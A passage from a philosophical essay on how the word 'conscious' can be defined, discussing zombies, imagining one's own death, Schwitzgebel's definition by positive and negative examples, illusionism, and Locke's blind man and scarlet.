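The comparison explains how people could come to believe in a light that isn't there, but it doesn't show that they have. Papineau himself won't define consciousness as whatever a creature can recognise in itself, because that definition would imply that a hurt baby feels nothing. So the baby must have something else in common with an adult in pain. He can answer that they share pain, and that we needn't suppose they share anything more general. But this answer doesn't help with creatures whose experiences, if any, are unlike any of ours.

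Chin thinks Papineau gives up too early. Biologists have several definitions of a species, which divide up the same animals differently. Chin argues that biologists can legitimately choose between these definitions according to what they are studying, and that consciousness researchers can do the same, so long as evidence limits their choice. Block had objected to such decisions, and Chin expects the complaint that after scientists have reclassified a creature, people will still ask whether its so-called consciousness feels the same as theirs. Chin replies partly by distinguishing several things that "subjectivity" can mean, including having felt qualities and having a perspective on the world. That may make the choice of definition less arbitrary. But redrawing the boundary of a warbler's species does the warbler no harm, while whether a lobster in boiling water feels pain matters a great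 deal to the lobster, whichever definition researchers choose.

None of this makes "conscious" meaningless, any more than thinning hair makes "bald" meaningless. But it does show that comparing a person with a stone contributes little to a definition, because the person counts as conscious and the stone doesn't wherever the line between them falls.

### Everything except what it is like

A good negative example would differ from a conscious person only in not being conscious. Wittgenstein's discussion of the stone comes close to providing one. After denying that human beings would all be unconscious in the ordinary sense, he adds the thought that he himself would not have consciousness as he now has it. This imagined person, awake and behaving normally but having no experiences, is nearly a zombie.

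Philosophers usually stipulate that a zombie is physically identical to a person. It laughs at jokes, winces at the dentist's and insists that it is conscious. The zombie avoids the defect that Block found in Searle's contrast with coma, because it is awake, can use all its information and lacks only experience.

A zombie is described as having everything a person has except that there is nothing it is like to be one. This doesn't help anyone who doesn't yet understand "what it is like", because they don't know what to subtract. Someone who has never heard of caffeine could learn something about what "coffee without caffeine" lacks by drinking ordinary coffee one evening and decaffeinated coffee the next, and noticing which kept her awake. Comparing a person with a zombie would reveal nothing, because any observable difference would mean it wasn't a zombie.

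How much the circularity matters depends on what the learner already understands. She cannot get the idea of experience from the zombie. But suppose she has experiences, has heard people call them conscious, and is unsure whether the word means being awake, being able to report things or having the experiences themselves. The zombie can then help her, because it is awake and makes reports, yet the speaker says it isn't conscious. She can rule out the first two meanings and choose the third, which she already had in mind.

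Zombies also create a problem for the idea that "conscious" gets most of its meaning from contrasts. A zombie child could learn the word from the same stones, boxers and sleeping relatives as an ordinary child, and would use it in the same way. If those examples alone gave the word its meaning, the zombie would mean the same thing by it as we do, and would be mistaken whenever it called itself conscious. Many people who take zombies seriously would rather say that our own experiences contribute to what we mean, but then they must give up the idea that the contrasts are sufficient.

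It is less clear that anybody really imagines a zombie. Wittgenstein supposes that, alone in his room, he imagines the people around him to be automata, and he sees them going about their business with fixed looks, as if in a trance. He then suggests telling oneself, out in the street, that the children over there are mere automata. He says the words will either become meaningless or produce an uncanny feeling. A zombie would be as lively as anyone else and wouldn't have a fixed look, so what he pictures in his room is more like a sleepwalker.

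Papineau accepts that zombies are imaginable but thinks they are impossible. He is replying to an argument by Saul Kripke that says, in outline, that if we can imagine zombies, they are possible, and that if they are possible, feelings must be something over and above the physical facts. Papineau identifies feelings with physical properties, so he thinks not even God could make a zombie. In his view, our ability to think of one shows only that we have two concepts for one thing. Someone who didn't know that Judy Garland was originally named Frances Gumm could think of a party that Garland attended and Gumm missed, though there could be no such party. Similarly, thinking of a zombie's lack of pain requires only the concept of pain, a concept of some brain state, and the word "not".

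If he is right, the zombie cannot be the possible case of something without consciousness that the weaker form of the contrast principle requires. It can still help explain a word, because an impossible example can show which concept a speaker has in mind, though only to a listener who already has the concept. People understand the phrase "largest prime number," for example, well enough to follow the proof that there isn't one.

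### The spectator at the funeral

Sigmund Freud held that nobody can imagine their own death, because whenever we try, "we survive ourselves as spectators". He made this claim in *Reflections on War and Death*, written during the First World War and published in English in 1918. A man who pictures his funeral, for example, sees the coffin and the mourners. Freud took this to support the claim that everyone is unconsciously convinced of their own immortality.

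But a picture can have a point of view without including a viewer. When a film shows an empty room, audiences don't take the room to contain a camera, although one was there to film it. The man can likewise picture his funeral without imagining that he attends it. Freud's spectator is a problem only if the man tries to imagine what the funeral will be like *for him*.

In 2007 the philosopher Shaun Nichols described the difficulty of imagining one's own non-existence: "I have to imagine that I perceive or know about my ..." He explains it with theories of how imagination works, rejecting Freud's explanation. According to these theories, people reason about what they imagine much as they reason about what they believe, so someone who imagines heavy rain will also imagine wet streets. Nobody can consistently believe "I do not exist", because anyone who thinks it must exist, and the same inference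 interferes when a woman tries to imagine it. She can much more easily imagine that someone she thinks of by name doesn't exist, even if that person is herself. Nichols concludes that the obstacle makes belief in immortality easier to hold but does not force people to believe in it.

### What people say about a dead man

The psychologist Jesse Bering tested whether this difficulty affects people's judgements about others. In his 2002 experiment, which the University of Arkansas' *Reading the Minds of the Dead* describes, 84 people each read a one-page story about a character's feelings and thoughts, ending with his sudden death. Bering then asked whether the dead man still had biological needs, such as the need to eat, and whether he still had physical sensations such as hunger, perceptions, emotions, desires, or thoughts and knowledge. Afterwards, he used a questionnaire to sort the participants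 into six groups by their beliefs about the afterlife. One group, whom he called extinctivists, believed that consciousness ends completely at death.

In Scientific American's *Never Say Die*, Bering explains that the dead man, Richard, had driven into a utility pole, and that the questions included whether he could still taste the breath mint he had eaten just beforehand. Most participants believed in some kind of afterlife and, unsurprisingly, most said that parts of his mind continued. But by Bering's count, 32% of the extinctivists' answers also implied that emotions and desires survive, and 36% implied that knowledge, memory or belief does. One extinctivist, who thought the questions were silly, said that of course Richard knew he was dead, because there is no afterlife and Richard could see that now. Extinctivists and agnostics also took about twice as long to deny that Richard had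 thoughts and emotions as to deny that he had other states.

Bering's explanation is that people judge what death is like from their own experience. They can easily suppose that a dead man isn't hungry, because they have often not been hungry themselves, but they find it hard to suppose that he has no thoughts, because they have never experienced having none. *Simulation constraints, afterlife beliefs, and common-sense dualism* (2006), a published comment on Bering's theory, argues that people try to simulate a dead person's mind only if they already assume that there is still a mind to simulate, so the simulation cannot explain why they believe in an afterlife.

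The answers may also have less to do with experience than Bering supposes. A woman in dreamless sleep still knows her telephone number and still loves her children, even if she is experiencing nothing. Knowledge and love in this sense can continue without experience, whereas tasting a breath mint requires it. A participant who said that Richard still loved his wife might have meant love in this sense, or just that his love had never changed. That would also explain the slow answers, since a question with two meanings takes longer to answer.

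A later experiment with children raises a different problem for Bering's theory. He and David Bjorklund showed 200 children aged three to twelve a puppet show in which an alligator ate a mouse. Of the youngest children, 85% said that the mouse's brain no longer worked, yet most of them then said, for example, that he was hungry or still angry with his brother. Young children know what it is like not to be hungry, so they can't have called the mouse hungry because they were unable to imagine him not being hungry. They seem not to have connected having a mind with having a working brain.

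Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues, in *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, repeated the task with 10,195 adults in 24 countries. Participants read about Bill, whose grandmother had died in hospital. In one version a doctor spoke to him about her death, and in the other a priest told him that she was with God. Participants then said whether each of six states continued after she died. The table gives the percentage who said each state continued, overall and in two countries with very different results.

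| State | All countries | Netherlands | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling hungry | 5% | 2% | 13% |
| Having a working brain | 11% | 4% | 26% |
| Hearing | 33% | 15% | 51% |
| Knowing | 42% | 17% | 65% |
| Wanting | 42% | 19% | 72% |
| Loving | 59% | 31% | 82% |

At least 48% of participants must have thought that she still loved without a working brain. The figure for hearing is evidence against participants having meant only lasting attitudes, because hearing happens at a particular time. Even so, the most common response in most countries was that everything had stopped. Hoogeveen and colleagues also found that religious participants and those who had read the priest's version were more likely to say that states continued. The two national samples aren't strictly comparable, since the Dutch participants came from an online panel and the Singaporeans were students. But a great many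 people judge that a dead person experiences nothing, even though being dead is hard to imagine.

Hoogeveen and colleagues say that over 50% of the extinctivists in Bering's original study thought that emotion or knowledge continued after death, but Bering's own figures are 32% and 36%. Their figure may count people who gave at least one such answer, while Bering's count the answers themselves.

### Conceiving without imagining

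People who try to imagine being dead often imagine an experience instead. Bering quotes the philosopher Thomas W. Clark, who complained that those who expect "nothing" after death turn it into a condition, such as blackness, and then imagine themselves in it. Blackness is something one sees, so being surrounded by it for ever would be an experience. The Spanish writer Miguel de Unamuno, whom Scientific American also quotes, tried to fill his consciousness with a representation of no consciousness and reported that the effort caused "the most tormenting dizziness".

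A stronger imagination wouldn't have helped Unamuno. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) describes imagining as representing without aiming at things as they actually, presently and subjectively are. Someone can therefore imagine a perspective other than her own, such as that of a child on the first day of school. But an unconscious person has no perspective, so imagining her condition from the inside would mean representing a set of experiences with none in it, and nothing would count as doing that.

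People can understand many things they cannot imagine. Descartes pointed out that nobody can form a distinct mental picture of a figure with a thousand sides, but anyone who can count knows how it differs from a figure with 999. Wittgenstein held that understanding a proposition no more requires imagining something than it requires making a sketch. Conceiving of something, in the sense of understanding it, means grasping what would make a thought about it true and what would follow if that thought were true.

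Baggini, in *Memento mori*, applies this distinction to death. He agrees that nobody can imagine being dead, but thinks it is very easy to conceive of one's own non-existence, since one need only think of the world in 1066. The example works for non-existence, but it isn't quite the contrast that consciousness needs, because no modern reader existed in 1066, conscious or unconscious. A negative example for "conscious" should be something that exists but has no experiences, as most people believe is true of a stone.

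A surgical patient can think that at half past two she was lying on the operating table and experiencing nothing. She knows that this thought would be false if she had felt the incision and forgotten it, and that a squeeze by her hand during the operation would be some evidence that she had. If the thought is true, the surgeon caused her no pain. This is enough for her to reason about her own unconsciousness, and even to worry that she might be wrong about it, though she has no idea what it was like because it was not like anything.

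She could not have had this thought without already understanding "experience", so someone might object that the example comes too late to help define the word. Likewise, a child couldn't learn what a parent is by meeting orphans, but a child who already has parents might learn from an orphan that cooking the meals and paying for school doesn't make an aunt a parent.

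## A definition by positive and negative examples

A person who has experiences but is unsure which of her states people call "conscious" can learn something from hearing what doesn't count. Schwitzgebel's *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* bases its definition on this, listing things that are conscious and things that aren't. Nearly all the contrasts fall within one person's waking life. Someone with a headache feels the headache but doesn't feel her fingernails growing, and she can see the difference without thinking about being unconscious.

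### The two lists

Schwitzgebel's positive examples include sensory experiences, such as the look of a printed page, the hum of a computer fan, the taste of a drink, and the swarm of colours that appears when people press their palms against their closed eyes. They also include mental images, such as a picture of the Eiffel Tower or "Happy Birthday" sung silently, and emotions, such as the fear that follows a near-accident on the road. He adds thoughts and cravings that the reader can vividly remember, dreams, and the same kinds of experience in other people.

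The negative examples include bodily processes, such as the absorption of fats in the gut, but the more useful ones are mental. Until somebody asks, a person has no experience of her readiness to answer "twenty-four" to "six times four", or of her standing plan to stop for lunch at 11:45. She doesn't experience the earliest stages of hearing or the scene behind her head. She also doesn't experience a masked image, which appears on a screen for a few thousandths of a second before another image covers it, even if the first image affects what she does next. Schwitzgebel mentions dreamless sleep last and says only that we normally think it involves no experience.

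On this definition, consciousness is the most obvious feature that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack. "Obvious" here means obvious to someone thinking about minds in the ordinary way.

Schwitzgebel's lists rule out several wrong guesses. The diarist could not tell from her own samples whether "C" meant "conscious", "mine", "now" or "noticed". The positive examples rule out "mine" because they include other people's pains, and "now" because they include remembered frights. They also include dreams, so "conscious" can't mean "awake". The negative examples include knowledge of arithmetic, so it can't mean "mental". The lists don't rule out "noticed" as easily.

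Schwitzgebel accepts that no list of examples can rule out every wrong guess, as Wittgenstein showed with his two nuts. He imagines teaching his eight-year-old daughter the word "rectangle" by drawing rectangles on the left of an envelope and other shapes on the right, all with a blue pen. She could conclude that rectangles have to be blue, or on the left, but she won't, because eight-year-olds don't think that way. His readers could likewise invent a feature that fits every example, such as being conscious and within thirty miles of the Earth's surface. He tells them not to "try to be too clever and creative". The definition therefore depends on its readers all making the same guess.

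### Teaching someone "pink"

Schwitzgebel also requires the definition to leave room to wonder about open questions, such as whether snails have experiences and whether consciousness is a physical process. He calls this condition wonderfulness. It excludes some features that fit both lists. For example, defining "conscious" as "able to report one's own states" would settle, without any study of snails, that they lack consciousness, and defining it as "sensitive to touch or light" would settle that they have it.

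The room to wonder can be temporary. Someone who sees the equation y = x² − 2x + 2 can wonder where its curve crosses the x-axis. The right-hand side equals (x − 1)² + 1, which is never less than 1, so the curve never crosses. She could wonder about a crossing even though it was impossible. Similarly, an argument may someday show that consciousness is a process in the brain, or that it isn't, and the definition doesn't have to settle the question in advance.

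Philosophers have often claimed that experiences are private, indescribable, known without error or non-physical. Schwitzgebel includes none of these claims in his definition, and guesses that none is true of every experience. To show that a definition can work without them, he describes teaching "pink" to someone whose language has no word for it. The teacher shows her a pink pen, a pink shirt and a pink light, mentions cherry blossom and ham, and shows her medium reds, pale blues and oranges as examples of things that aren't pink. She will soon sort new objects much as everyone else does. She doesn't need to know whether pinkness belongs to the shirt, to the light or to her own mind, and it would be strange for her to demand a theory of colour before agreeing that pink things exist.

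The comparison fairly shows that people can use a word without a theory of what it refers to, but "pink" is easier to teach. The learner sees the pale blue shirt as clearly as the pink one, so she can compare them. She can't compare a headache with the growth of her fingernails, because she feels only the headache. The teacher can also hand her a salmon-coloured scarf and see whether she puts it with the pink things. It is harder to check whether she has sorted an unnoticed hum correctly.

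Anthis (2022), in *Consciousness Semanticism*, argues, much as Papineau does about the lobster, that pointing to one's own experience doesn't settle what else the word "conscious" applies to. If so, the room Schwitzgebel leaves to wonder whether snails are conscious would be a sign that there is no fact to find out.

Yet some words do apply beyond the samples people learned them from. People called certain lumps of metal "gold" for thousands of years before anyone knew about atomic numbers, and there was already a fact about whether a new lump was gold, because the samples shared a hidden nature. "Conscious" can work like "gold" only if its positive examples also have something important in common, and they might instead be a hodgepodge, like the stars in a constellation, which are related only by how they look from Earth. Schwitzgebel assumes that the examples do have something important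 in common, and acknowledges that this is a substantive commitment.

### The 2026 version

*AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026), which argues that nobody knows whether machines will be conscious, defines consciousness in the same way with new examples. Readers find the positive examples by pinching the back of a hand, humming a tune silently, and imagining being asked to escort a peacock across the country. The negative examples are now all mental: the early visual processing that works out an object's shape, the processes that adjust a person's face when she meets a friendly stranger, and the knowledge that pomegranates are red, which she had five minutes ago but was not using. The new list is safer because it omits the masked image and dreamless sleep, both of which researchers dispute.

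"Wonderfulness" has also changed its meaning. In 2016 it was a condition on the definition. In the book it is one of ten features, including unity and privacy, that consciousness might necessarily have, and it means that consciousness appears, perhaps wrongly, to be irreducible to anything physical or functional. Schwitzgebel argues that neither looking inward nor analysing the concept can show that any of the ten is essential.

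Schwitzgebel argues that the examples pick out plain consciousness rather than consciousness-with-access, which is experience that is always available for reasoning and report. He thinks plain consciousness is the simpler and more obvious concept. If access were part of the shared concept, denying that experience is always accessible would sound as absurd as denying that rectangles have four sides, yet many philosophers do deny it. He admits that this argument is "hardly conclusive", since a concept can have consequences that most people miss.

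### Feet in shoes

Schwitzgebel deliberately left a large class of cases off both lists, those in which a person isn't attending to a stimulus. A woman absorbed in a novel may faintly experience the pressure of her shoes, or she may not experience it until she thinks about them. The psychologist William James believed that people feel every part of the body all the time. Julian Jaynes, another psychologist, wrote that when he was immersed in ideas he was rarely conscious even of where he was. If James is right, "experience" and "attended experience" both fit the lists but refer to different things, so a reader could learn the wrong meaning.

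Checking whether you can feel your shoes makes you attend to them. Philosophers compare a person who does this to a child who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever he opens the door. *Do You Have Constant Tactile Experience of Your Feet in Your Shoes?*, a chapter of Schwitzgebel's 2011 book *Perplexities of Consciousness*, describes his attempt to avoid this problem.

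Schwitzgebel lent beepers to 21 people, about half of them graduate students in philosophy, who wore them for three or four hours on each of four days. The beeper sounded at random six to eight times a session, and the wearer immediately noted what she had been experiencing just before the beep. He interviewed her about these experiences within a day. Some participants reported their whole experience, while others reported only on vision, touch, the far right of the visual field or the left foot. The table gives the share of each person's samples that included the experience in question. Some people appear in more than one row.

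| Experience | People | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Any visual experience | 13 | 56% to 100% (eight people at 100%) |
| Far right of the visual field | 4 | 50% to 89% |
| Any touch | 8 | 50% to 89% |
| Touch in the left foot | 4 | 16%, 18%, 80%, 92% |

Taken at face value, the results support neither James nor Jaynes. Ten participants were initially inclined to think experience was sparse and eleven that it was abundant, but all of them finished somewhere in between. Schwitzgebel is wary of the answers. A person who remembers green trees on her left may be reporting the trees rather than an experience of them, and wearing a beeper may have made people attend to their feet more than usual. A group of four is also too small to show much except that people can differ a great deal.

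The participants may also have understood "experience" differently. The two who rarely felt a foot might have taken it to mean "attended experience". Some evidence against this is that all but one of the 21 said confidently, at least once, that they had experienced something without attending to it, including people who had begun with a very sparse view. If "experience" had meant "attended experience" to them, they could not have discovered this, because unattended experience would have been a contradiction. But Schwitzgebel had spent hours discussing the meaning of "experience" with them, so they may have learned the broader concept from him and not from examples.

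In the 2011 chapter, he admitted that several concepts might fit his examples and that he could not be sure everyone had the same one. In 2016, he answered with the wonderfulness condition. People argue about whether experience extends beyond attention, so the concept they share must leave that question open, which rules out "attended experience". This is a good answer, but it is a rule stated in words, so the examples alone don't settle which concept he means.

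### Masked images and blindsight

A masked image would be an ideal negative example if we could be sure that the viewer had no experience of it. Like an ordinary sight, it is visual and affects what the viewer does, and only the experience seems to be missing. Blindsight would work equally well. But in both cases the main evidence that there is no experience is that people say so, and someone who saw a faint flicker may say that she saw nothing.

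In 2015 Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau tried to remove this uncertainty. They showed people two masked displays in a row, only one of which contained a pattern. People judged the pattern's orientation both times and said which judgement they were more confident about. If people could perceive the pattern without experiencing it, they should sometimes have judged its orientation better than chance while being no more confident in that judgement than in the one about the display without a pattern. Peters and Lau found no sign of this. Unconscious perception may still happen, but it may be harder to produce by masking than textbooks suggest.

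It is also doubtful whether people have no experience of images they fail to notice. Arien Mack and Irvin Rock asked people to compare the arms of a cross that appeared for a fifth of a second, and many failed to report another shape beside it. Mack and Rock concluded that these people had no experience of the shape. In 2025 Makaela Nartker, Chaz Firestone, Howard Egeth and Ian Phillips reported similar tests on about 25,000 people. Those who said they had noticed nothing still guessed better than chance about features such as the shape's position or colour. They were also biased towards answering "no" when asked if they had noticed anything. Unconscious perception could explain the good guesses, but the bias makes it likely that some of these people had seen the shape faintly.

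Phillips argued in 2021 that blindsight, too, is faint conscious vision that patients are reluctant to call seeing. Chiara Mazzi and colleagues had found something like this in 2016 in a patient known as S.L. When S.L. could answer only "yes" or "no" about having seen anything, S.L. guessed better than chance even after answering "no". When S.L. could also report a brief glimpse, the guesses were better than chance only if S.L. reported at least a glimpse. Matthias Michel and Lau replied to Phillips that patients' awareness is sometimes far weaker than their success in guessing would suggest, but they accepted that it does not always disappear completely.

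A doubtful negative example does less harm to the definition than one might expect. Researchers who disagree about S.L. agree on what they are disagreeing about, so they must already have the concept from somewhere other than blindsight. Nobody seriously disputes the examples of unused knowledge, the multiplication and the pomegranates, but they distinguish consciousness less sharply than blindsight would. That knowledge is inactive at the time, so the examples could define "active in the mind" just as well. The 2026 list therefore relies heavily on early vision and the control of facial expression, which are active but apparently not experienced.

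### A robot that sees red

Schwitzgebel also assumes that ordinary thinking about the mind contains one obvious category that fits the lists. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery tested something close to this in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2010). In one story, a simple robot with a video camera for eyes picks out a red box from three boxes and moves it as instructed. In another, the box gives the robot an electric shock, and the robot lets go and keeps away from it. Sytsma and Machery asked philosophers and people without philosophical training whether the robot saw red in the first story and felt pain in the second. Philosophers tended to answer "no" to both questions, while the others tended to say that the robot saw red but felt no pain.

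Philosophers treat seeing red and feeling pain as two standard examples of the same thing. If other people did too, we would expect them to say either that the robot does both or that it does neither. Sytsma and Machery concluded that most people don't have the philosophers' concept. They suggested that people care more about whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant, since participants were more willing to say that a robot smelled an unfamiliar chemical than that it smelled vomit. Sytsma later preferred a different explanation, that people think of redness as a property of the box that a camera can detect, and of pain as belonging to a living body.

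Critics pointed out that "see" can just mean "detect". Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols found that people were less inclined to say that a robot saw a colour when they could say instead that it had detected one. In 2008, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz had found that people will say that a company intends something but not that it feels joy, which suggests that people do treat feelings as a group. Sytsma and Eyuphan Ozdemir disagreed, arguing in 2019 from further studies that the philosophers' concept is not widespread.

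These experiments don't test the definition directly, because they record how people use words before seeing Schwitzgebel's lists. English has no common word for pale green, but an English speaker can pick out the category within a minute of seeing some samples. A better test would give people the lists and ask them to sort new cases, such as an itch, a rise in blood pressure and Jimmy's detection of red. If most people sorted them alike, the definition would have worked, even if they had no word for the category beforehand. But if Sytsma is right about redness, some people might take "visual experience" to mean the things they see, and so misunderstand the first example.

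### If nothing lacks consciousness

If experience is present throughout nature, as panpsychists hold, the negative examples may not be negative. In that case, Schwitzgebel takes "consciousness" to mean the feature that the positive examples have and that people *falsely assume* the negative ones lack. A false example can still help teach a word. For instance, the space station can serve as a negative example of "gravity" even though gravity is present there.

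He may not need the fallback often, because most of his negative examples show only that a process is not part of a person's own experience. If the cells in a woman's fingertip had some dim experience of their own, she still would not feel her nails growing, as she feels her headache. A panpsychist can therefore accept the lists, as long as nobody takes them to say that fingernails have no experiences at all. However, the examples then also fit "part of some person's experience". Snails could not be conscious under that definition, so the wonderfulness condition is again needed to exclude it.

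### Frankish's dilemma

Schwitzgebel wrote the 2016 paper in reply to the philosopher Keith Frankish, who defends illusionism, the view that phenomenal consciousness seems to exist but does not. Illusionists accept that people have headaches and see sunsets, but deny that these states have phenomenal qualities of the kind many philosophers describe.

Frankish argues that believers in phenomenal consciousness face a dilemma. If they say that it is private, indescribable or non-physical, they are describing something that probably doesn't exist. If they drop these claims, they may be left with only our tendency to make certain judgements about ourselves, which illusionists already accept. Schwitzgebel thinks his definition avoids both problems, because it assumes nothing dubious but still refers to something that puzzles people.

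Frankish (2016) replied in *Not Disillusioned* that the definition is so innocent that an illusionist can accept it. The states on the positive list exist, and they may well share a feature. On his view, that feature consists of properties that dispose us to judge, wrongly, that the states have phenomenal qualities. He credited Schwitzgebel with giving both sides a neutral description of what they are trying to explain.

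Frankish uses the Gregundrum to explain how people could pick out a feature while being wrong about it. A Gregundrum is a solid object that looks, from the right angle, like a Penrose triangle, a figure that cannot exist in three dimensions. Someone who believes every Gregundrum is an impossible triangle can still recognise Gregundra reliably.

Schwitzgebel partly anticipates this reply. A snail presumably makes no judgements about its experiences, so if consciousness were a tendency to make such judgements, snails would lack it by definition. Yet we can still wonder whether snails are conscious. This is a good objection to Frankish's account as a definition, but Frankish can offer the account as a discovery about what the examples have in common. People could once wonder whether water was made of hydrogen and oxygen, and Schwitzgebel's own standard doesn't require that we always be able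 to wonder.

On Schwitzgebel's blog, a commenter called François suggested that the definition might contain hidden assumptions. The formula x² − 2x + 2 already determines whether its curve crosses the x-axis, though this isn't obvious at a glance. Similarly, the concept of consciousness might rule out anything physical in a way that people notice only after reflection, in which case the definition would only seem innocent. Schwitzgebel (2016) conceded that if this were so, he would have failed in his aim, but he thinks such commitments are more likely to come from combining the concept with others. For example, someone who wonders whether she could float above her own corpse and see it may be relying on assumptions about seeing.

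François answered that anyone who asks whether consciousness is physical is already combining it with an idea of the physical. That seems right. The definition gives illusionists and their opponents a shared subject, but it doesn't show that the illusionists are wrong about it.

### Mandik's circle

In *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, the philosopher Pete Mandik (2016) observes that philosophers define the technical terms "qualia", "phenomenal property" and "what-it's-like-ness" in terms of one another. He argues that these terms therefore have too little content to make it informative to affirm or deny that such things exist, a position he calls qualia quietism. He doesn't think everyday language offers a way out of the circle. Pop stars sing about knowing what it's like to fall in love, but he has found only philosophers of mind turning this into "there is something it is like".

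Closer to Truth's *Mandik's Qualia Quietism* reports a further argument from 2025, which Mandik calls the case from chaos. Some writers use "qualia" for properties of experiences, others for the experiences themselves, and others for the things experienced.

Definition by example is a natural answer to the circularity charge, because a learner can pinch her hand and feel an example instead of relying on another definition. Schwitzgebel uses the word "experience" to direct readers to the examples, not as part of the definition. The case from chaos is harder to answer, since people would talk chaotically about consciousness if they had picked out different features. But people might also point to the same rainbow and disagree about whether it is an object, an event or a pattern of light.

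*Kanting qualia*, a post on the blog Doubtology, instead defends "phenomenal" with ideas from Immanuel Kant, who used "phenomena" for things as they appear to us. Mandik replies that the defence is circular, regressive, trivial and vacuous. In *Qualifying Qualia*, the blogger partly concedes and suggests that the two views are not so far apart.

A quietist could also accept Schwitzgebel's lists as explaining the everyday word "conscious" and still see no use for "phenomenal". Schwitzgebel comes close to agreeing in his 2026 book, where he calls "phenomenal" optional jargon for separating this sense of "conscious" from others, such as being awake.

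### A partly verbal dispute

If illusionists can accept the definition, they and their opponents may disagree mainly about a word. In *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, Niikawa (2021) considers several ways of explaining "phenomenal consciousness" and asks whether anyone could reasonably doubt that it exists.

| What the explanation includes | Open to reasonable doubt? |
|---|---|
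| There is some way the person feels | No |
| It is what a person attends to when she points inward | No |
| It includes colours, tastes and smells as people experience them | No |
| It seems different from anything physical or functional | No |
| It really is different from anything physical or functional | Yes |
| It is indescribable, intrinsic or private | Yes |
| Anyone who seems to have it does have it | Depends on whether it has to be non-physical |

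Niikawa concludes that the two sides mainly disagree about whether to define consciousness as non-physical. Illusionists do, and so have good reason to doubt that it exists. Their opponents don't, and they find the doubt absurd because it sounds to them like the claim that having a headache feels no different from losing a hair. Niikawa thinks even illusionists would not say that.

Brown and Papineau, in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, reach a similar verdict on the dispute between illusionists and physicalists who think that consciousness exists and is a physical process. Both groups hold the same beliefs about what the world contains. Brown and Papineau compare "conscious" with "caloric" and "star". Scientists once thought that heat involved a fluid called caloric, and when they found no such fluid, they said that caloric did not exist. Astronomers once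 thought that stars were set in spheres that turned around the Earth, and when they found no spheres, they said that stars were something else.

According to Brown and Papineau, nothing in the earlier use of either word forced the choice. While everyone believed in the fluid and the spheres, nobody had reason to decide whether they were part of what the words meant. Similarly, while nearly everyone thought the mind was non-physical, nobody had to decide whether "conscious" implied being non-physical.

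Schwitzgebel has in effect made that decision. He leaves out any claim that consciousness is non-physical, and so treats "conscious" as astronomers treated "star". An illusionist who uses "consciousness" to mean something non-physical, and says there is none, doesn't contradict him.

Brown and Papineau also argue that pointing cannot fix a meaning on its own, as Wittgenstein showed with his example of pointing at a pencil. Negative examples can help narrow the meaning. If a speaker points at a shoe and adds "but not this handbag", and both are made of the same leather, the word cannot mean leather.

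The dispute is only partly about words. Dualists, who think that experiences are something beyond the physical world, disagree with both groups about what exists. Choosing a definition also won't explain why people find it so natural to think of consciousness as non-physical.

### Assuming an absence without describing it

Schwitzgebel never describes what it is like to lack consciousness. Saying that a person doesn't experience the growth of her fingernails names a process and denies that she experiences it. This describes the absence from the outside, even though the process is in her own body. She believes it partly because she finds nothing when she attends to her nails. The masked images showed that finding nothing isn't proof, but if Schwitzgebel's fallback works, the example can teach the word even when the absence is not real. So the learner has to assume an absence, but nobody has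 to describe it from the inside.

A critic can object that the learner must still understand what she is assuming. An exercise from the beeper study helps with this. When a participant in one of the visual groups first reported no visual experience before a beep, Schwitzgebel usually explained the difference between seeing blackness, as in a dark room, and having no visual experience, as with the area behind her head. That area doesn't look black, because it doesn't look any way at all. He then asked whether a twin identical to her except for having no visual experience could have had the same experience at that moment. A few participants found this too hard to imagine, but most found it helpful.

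People cannot see the area behind their heads, and they can think about this limited absence while they are conscious. A person can extend the idea to hearing, touch, thought and everything else, until she is thinking of someone with no experience of any kind. She recognised the lack of sight behind her only by comparing it with other experiences, and she can make a comparison here too because she is awake, like the surgical patient thinking about her operation. The person she is thinking of has no experiences to compare, but does not need to make the comparison.

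The positive examples require more of the learner than the negative ones do. Schwitzgebel expects her to pick up "pink" only if she isn't colour-blind, and he expects his readers to have had most of the experiences he mentions. Someone who had never seen a colour would learn nothing about how pink looks from the pen, the shirt and the cherry blossom, however many blue and orange things the teacher put beside them.

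## Explaining colour to people who have never seen it

Someone who learns "pink" from a pen and a shirt can also look at blue or orange things, so colour words have plenty of contrasts. If consciousness were hard to define only because nobody can describe its absence, colours should be easy to define, even for a person who has never seen one. John Locke thought that no definition could explain a colour to such a person.

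### Scarlet and the trumpet

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), Locke describes a studious blind man who tried to learn from his books and friends what the names of colours meant, and one day boasted that he knew what "scarlet" meant. When a friend asked him what scarlet was, he said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought that nobody who relies on words alone will understand the name of a colour any better.

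Locke classed colours as simple ideas, which the mind cannot break into parts. He thought a definition explains one word by several others, each of which supplies part of the meaning. Since the idea of scarlet has no parts, he concluded, in a passage that IntraText reproduces, that names like "scarlet" are "not capable of any definition". He thought "rainbow" could be defined, because a person who has seen the colours but never a rainbow can learn what one is from an account of its shape, its size and the order of its bands. The same account would not help a blind man, because it uses colour words he could not have learned by looking.

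Contrasts don't help explain scarlet to a man who has never seen colour. His friends can tell him that scarlet is not green and not blue, and he will believe them, but he has never seen green or blue either, so he has no examples to compare.

The blind man's answer was better than Locke allowed. Spence and Di Stefano (2026), in *Aligning sensations*, point out that sighted people have often matched scarlet with the trumpet. They describe an experiment in which 31 people without synaesthesia (a condition in which, for example, sounds make a person see colours) chose colours for the sounds of instruments, and red was among their strongest matches for the trumpet. The colour and the sound may both seem exciting or alarming, or people may have connected trumpets with soldiers in red coats. Someone who can't see may pick up some of these associations. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018),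 in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who lost their sight early in life also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

Comparing scarlet to the sound of a trumpet conveys little about scarlet in particular. The painter Wassily Kandinsky matched the trumpet with light yellow as well as with red, so someone who knew only that scarlet is like a trumpet could not tell it from yellow. Nagel also thought such analogies were of little use, and said this should be clear to anyone who has seen red. Spence and Di Stefano know of no research on whether a person born blind who gained sight would match the trumpet with scarlet.

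### The missing shade of blue

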